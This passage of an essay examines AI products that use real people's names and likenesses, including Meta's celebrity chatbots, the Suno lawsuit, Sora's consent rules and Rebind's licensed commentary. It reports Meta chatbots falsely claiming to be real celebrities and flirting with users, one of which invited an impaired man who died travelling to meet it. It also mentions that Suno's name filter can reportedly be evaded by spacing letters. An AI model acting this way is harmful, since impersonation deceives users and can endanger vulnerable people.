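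An imitation that starts as a private request can become public. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of chatbots on Meta's social networks that used the names and likenesses of stars, including Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Users had made many of them with Meta's tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Swift. Meta said these were part of product testing. Users had interacted more than 10 million times with the employee's chatbots, which also included invented characters.

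Someone who builds a Taylor Swift chatbot for her own amusement does much the same as Newton's imagined user. Once she publishes it, other people come across it without having asked for it, and they may not know who made it. Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation" but allowed celebrity characters with a parody label. In several weeks of tests, Reuters found that some chatbots had no label and that they often insisted they were the real stars while flirting with the tester and inviting him to meet. A label does little good if the chatbot contradicts it. Grammarly's comments did nothing as bad, but they also appeared under a person's name, and the disclaimer meant to qualify that name was elsewhere in the panel. Meta deleted about a dozen of the chatbots shortly before Reuters published its report and declined to comment on the removals.

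A lawsuit against Suno, whose software generates songs from typed descriptions, comes closer to Newton's example. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell, David Lowery of the band Cracker and two other musicians filed a proposed class action in Boston on 31 August 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*, they typed "jason isbell" into the software and got a song called "Paper Bell", with fingerpicked guitar and a voice that they say imitated Isbell's. Suno has said it has filters to block artists' names as prompts. The musicians say this is false, and that users can also get round the filter by putting spaces between the letters of a name.

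The 84-page complaint makes no copyright claim, and the musicians say they do not own country music or any other style. They object to Suno making money from their names and identities. Expert Review produced the names itself, whereas Suno's users type them in. Isbell's name was also not in the title of the song Suno generated. If a court decided that merely responding to a name is a commercial use of it, chatbot companies would have reason to worry, since their software responds to Newton's name too.

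Imitation could harm Isbell more than Newton. A song that sounds like Isbell can compete with his own songs for listeners, and Suno users can make any number of such songs. Newton does not sell his editing to strangers, so an imitation of it does him little harm. That would change if he built an agent for Superhuman's store, because users could get a rough version of the same editing from a chatbot they already pay for.

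### Opt-in and opt-out in Sora

OpenAI tried several rules on consent within a few weeks. Its video app Sora 2, released at the end of September 2025, let people make realistic videos from a written description. OpenAI allowed videos of living people only if they had opted in. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul did, and he soon appeared in videos of police confronting him over a fake hit-and-run.

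Users generated the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness in Sora without his consent. On 20 October, SAG-AFTRA (2025), the American screen actors' union, issued a joint statement with OpenAI, Cranston and several talent agencies. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. NPR (2025) reported the opt-in policy as newly announced, but the joint statement and TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* both describe it as the policy from the start. OpenAI had apparently made the right rule but failed to enforce it. Earlier in October, two large agencies had opted their clients out of Sora, which should hardly have been necessary to protect their likenesses if the opt-in rule had worked.

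The dead had less protection. Users could make videos of historical figures until somebody objected, and some made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his daughter Bernice called "foolishness". According to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), OpenAI and King's estate announced on 16 October that OpenAI was pausing the use of his likeness. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that the authorised representatives of other public figures could ask for the same. This opt-out works only if a family sees the videos and knows whom to contact. Bernice King, a lawyer who runs the King Center, was well placed to do this, but to use a similar opt-out, David Abulafia's family would have had to find his name in a writing assistant within weeks of his death.

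OpenAI planned to be more generous to the owners of fictional characters. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised them controls "similar to the opt-in model for likeness" and said the company would try sharing revenue with those who wanted users to generate their characters (Altman, in *Sora update #1*). Under this plan, a cartoon character would get stronger protection than a dead historian, probably because studios can sue over characters and can also bring in business.

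There was little time to see how well any of this worked, because on 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was discontinuing Sora, which used a great deal of computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 26 April as the closing date for the app and website, and 24 September for the service that other companies' software used.

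### Paying experts for their words

John Kaag, the philosopher who called Grammarly's defence "garbage", had helped build a product that paid its experts. Rebind sells classic books with a chatbot that discusses them, using commentary that a writer or scholar recorded for it. Kaag recorded about 30 hours on Henry David Thoreau's *Walden*. He told Webster, who interviewed him for his university's website, that other commentators give at least 13 hours of interviews. Rebind launched in October 2024 with five titles. Each book costs $29.95, or $120 a year for all of them, according to Publishers Weekly's *Rebind Reimagines Classic Literature with AI Enhancement*. The commentators get an advance against royalties and a share of the revenue.

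When a reader asks a question, Rebind's software searches the recordings for relevant passages and joins them with generated text. Kaag told Webster that readers can always see which words the commentator said and which the AI produced. The recordings often contain the answer because Rebind's interviewers ask every question they think a reader might have. This gives Rebind much better material to search than Grammarly could have had, since a book like John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* doesn't explain what is wrong with a stranger's opening paragraph.

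Even so, the contract does not guarantee accuracy. Kaag told Times Higher Education that Rebind uses the commentary verbatim, but before the launch he had told Laura Kipnis, a cultural critic whom Rebind had hired to record 12 hours on *Romeo and Juliet*, that there would be "a little wiggle room" between what a commentator said and what a user got. Kaag's business partner, John Dubuque, told her that the software "will definitely hallucinate", meaning make things up (Kipnis, *I Am Laura Kipnis-Bot, and I Will Make Reading Sexy and Tragic*). The model of Daniel Dennett also misstated his views, though he had given permission for it. But Kipnis knew the risk before she took the money, and she could have refused.

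A contract also doesn't show that the person is the best authority. Kipnis is not a Shakespeare scholar, and said at Harvard that the assignment was "to be interesting more than it was to be an expert", according to Harvard Gazette's *Bot’s literary analysis wasn’t ‘brilliantly original’* (2024). A company that depends on licences will tend to get people who are well known, good at talking and comfortable with AI. Timnit Gebru, whose name came up in Newton's tests, would be unlikely to sign.

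A licence also has to come from someone entitled to grant it. Warner Music made a deal with Suno in November 2025 that gives participating artists control over whether new AI-generated music uses their names and voices. Isbell and the other plaintiffs point out that the deal doesn't help musicians outside it. They also argue that a record company can have the right to license a recording but not the performer's identity. By the same reasoning, a historian's publisher might be able to sell an AI company the text of her book, but that would not entitle the company to present her as a reviewer of students' essays.

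The terms need to cover later versions too. Meta created an AI character in collaboration with the influencer Kendall Jenner. Reuters reported that a later variant invited a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems to visit it in New York, and that he fell on the way and died. It isn't known whether Jenner had agreed to the variant.

The Authors Guild thinks companies can also undermine licensing by offering something similar without paying. It had expected books that readers could talk to, like Rebind's, to become a new source of income for authors. Then Amazon launched "Ask this Book", which answers readers' questions about a book using a model that, according to the Guild, had already been trained on it. Rebind's recordings have to be much better than such answers to be worth $29.95. Requiring consent to use someone's name would not solve this, because Amazon can answer questions about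 a novel without pretending to be the novelist.

### What would asking hundreds of people cost?

An opt-out takes the company little effort because the people named do most of the work. With opt-in, the company has to find them, explain the product and wait for an answer. Grammarly could have afforded this for Expert Review. Suppose it wanted 500 experts and one in five said yes, so it had to approach 2,500 people. At an hour each, that would take one employee about 15 months, or a team of five about three months. Paying each of the 500 experts $1,000 would cost $500,000, less than 0.1% of the company's reported annual revenue. Some people, such as Stephen King, would presumably want more, but the company could leave them out.

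Making the advice resemble the expert's would take far more work. Interviewing 500 people for 13 hours each would take 6,500 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one interviewer. In 2024, Rebind was planning two new titles a month; at that rate, reaching 500 would take over 20 years. Mehrotra's marketplace moves the work from the company to the experts, who would presumably do it only if they expected enough subscribers.

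Grammarly did not need 500 people to start, however. Rebind started with five titles. Kipnis was told that only a few of the people Rebind approached turned it down. One was the novelist Andre Dubus III, who said Kaag was "dancing with the devil". Grammarly might have been turned down more often, since Rebind chose its candidates carefully and offered them money. But Grammarly could have launched with 50 names and added others as they agreed.

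The software for this would have been as simple as an opt-out filter, but with a list of people who had agreed instead of people who had refused. If the model suggested anyone else, the comment would appear without a name. A list of people who had agreed would also block a name the model misspelled, which a list of refusals may let through, much as spaces between letters allegedly defeat Suno's filter.

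A general chatbot that could name only people who had given permission would be useless for discussing history or the news. Expert Review presented people as reviewers, a use narrow enough that Grammarly could have asked everyone involved for permission. This difference is a practical reason to expect more of Grammarly than of ChatGPT.

An opt-in rule would still have had drawbacks for users. A draft on an obscure subject would rarely have matched anyone on a list of 50, and advice about an industry might have left out its critics. The dead would have appeared only if someone could consent on their behalf, which might have excluded William Strunk.

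### The same advice without the names

Most of the published comments would have been just as useful with no name attached. A writer can follow advice to sharpen an opening, for example, without believing it came from Julia Angwin. In *Grammarly's sloppelganger saga*, Bonifield objected only to the names, which gave the AI writing tips "an appearance of authority", and was fine with Grammarly generating as many tips as it liked. Mehrotra told Patel that language models are very good at "averaging what everybody says". If so, most of their advice doesn't come from any one person. Expert prompts don't reliably improve a model's answers, so leaving the names out probably wouldn't have made the advice much worse.

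Without the names, users might have paid less attention to the advice. A student may consider a suggestion under Carreyrou's name more carefully than one from a grammar checker. Grammarly could have tested this by hiding the names from half its users and having readers rate the finished work without knowing which group wrote it. If users who saw the names accepted more suggestions but their work was rated no higher, the names would have made the advice more persuasive without making it better.

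Grammarly could have stopped showing users Carreyrou's name while still telling the model to comment as him. That would have ended the false endorsement, but it is also the kind of hidden use that worries Newton most. Nobody is owed credit for advice as common as adding sensory detail. But if the software suggested that a student discuss "surveillance capitalism" without mentioning Shoshana Zuboff, the student could end up using her idea without citing it.

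In that case a real quotation would serve the student better. The software could search published work for a relevant passage, show the exact words with a link, and explain under Grammarly's own name why they might apply to the draft. Before showing the quotation, it could compare it with the source letter by letter and check that the link opened the right page. Expert Review's bad links suggest it had no such check. Short quotations with a source don't normally need permission, so Grammarly could quote Gebru and other critics whether or not they liked the company.

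This would work well for people who have written guides to writing, such as Helen Sword and Strunk, whose "Omit needless words" fits many drafts. The software might still pick an unsuitable passage, but the student could read it and see that it didn't fit. Swisher gives Newton her suggestions in private, so the software would often find nothing of hers to quote and would have to leave her out.
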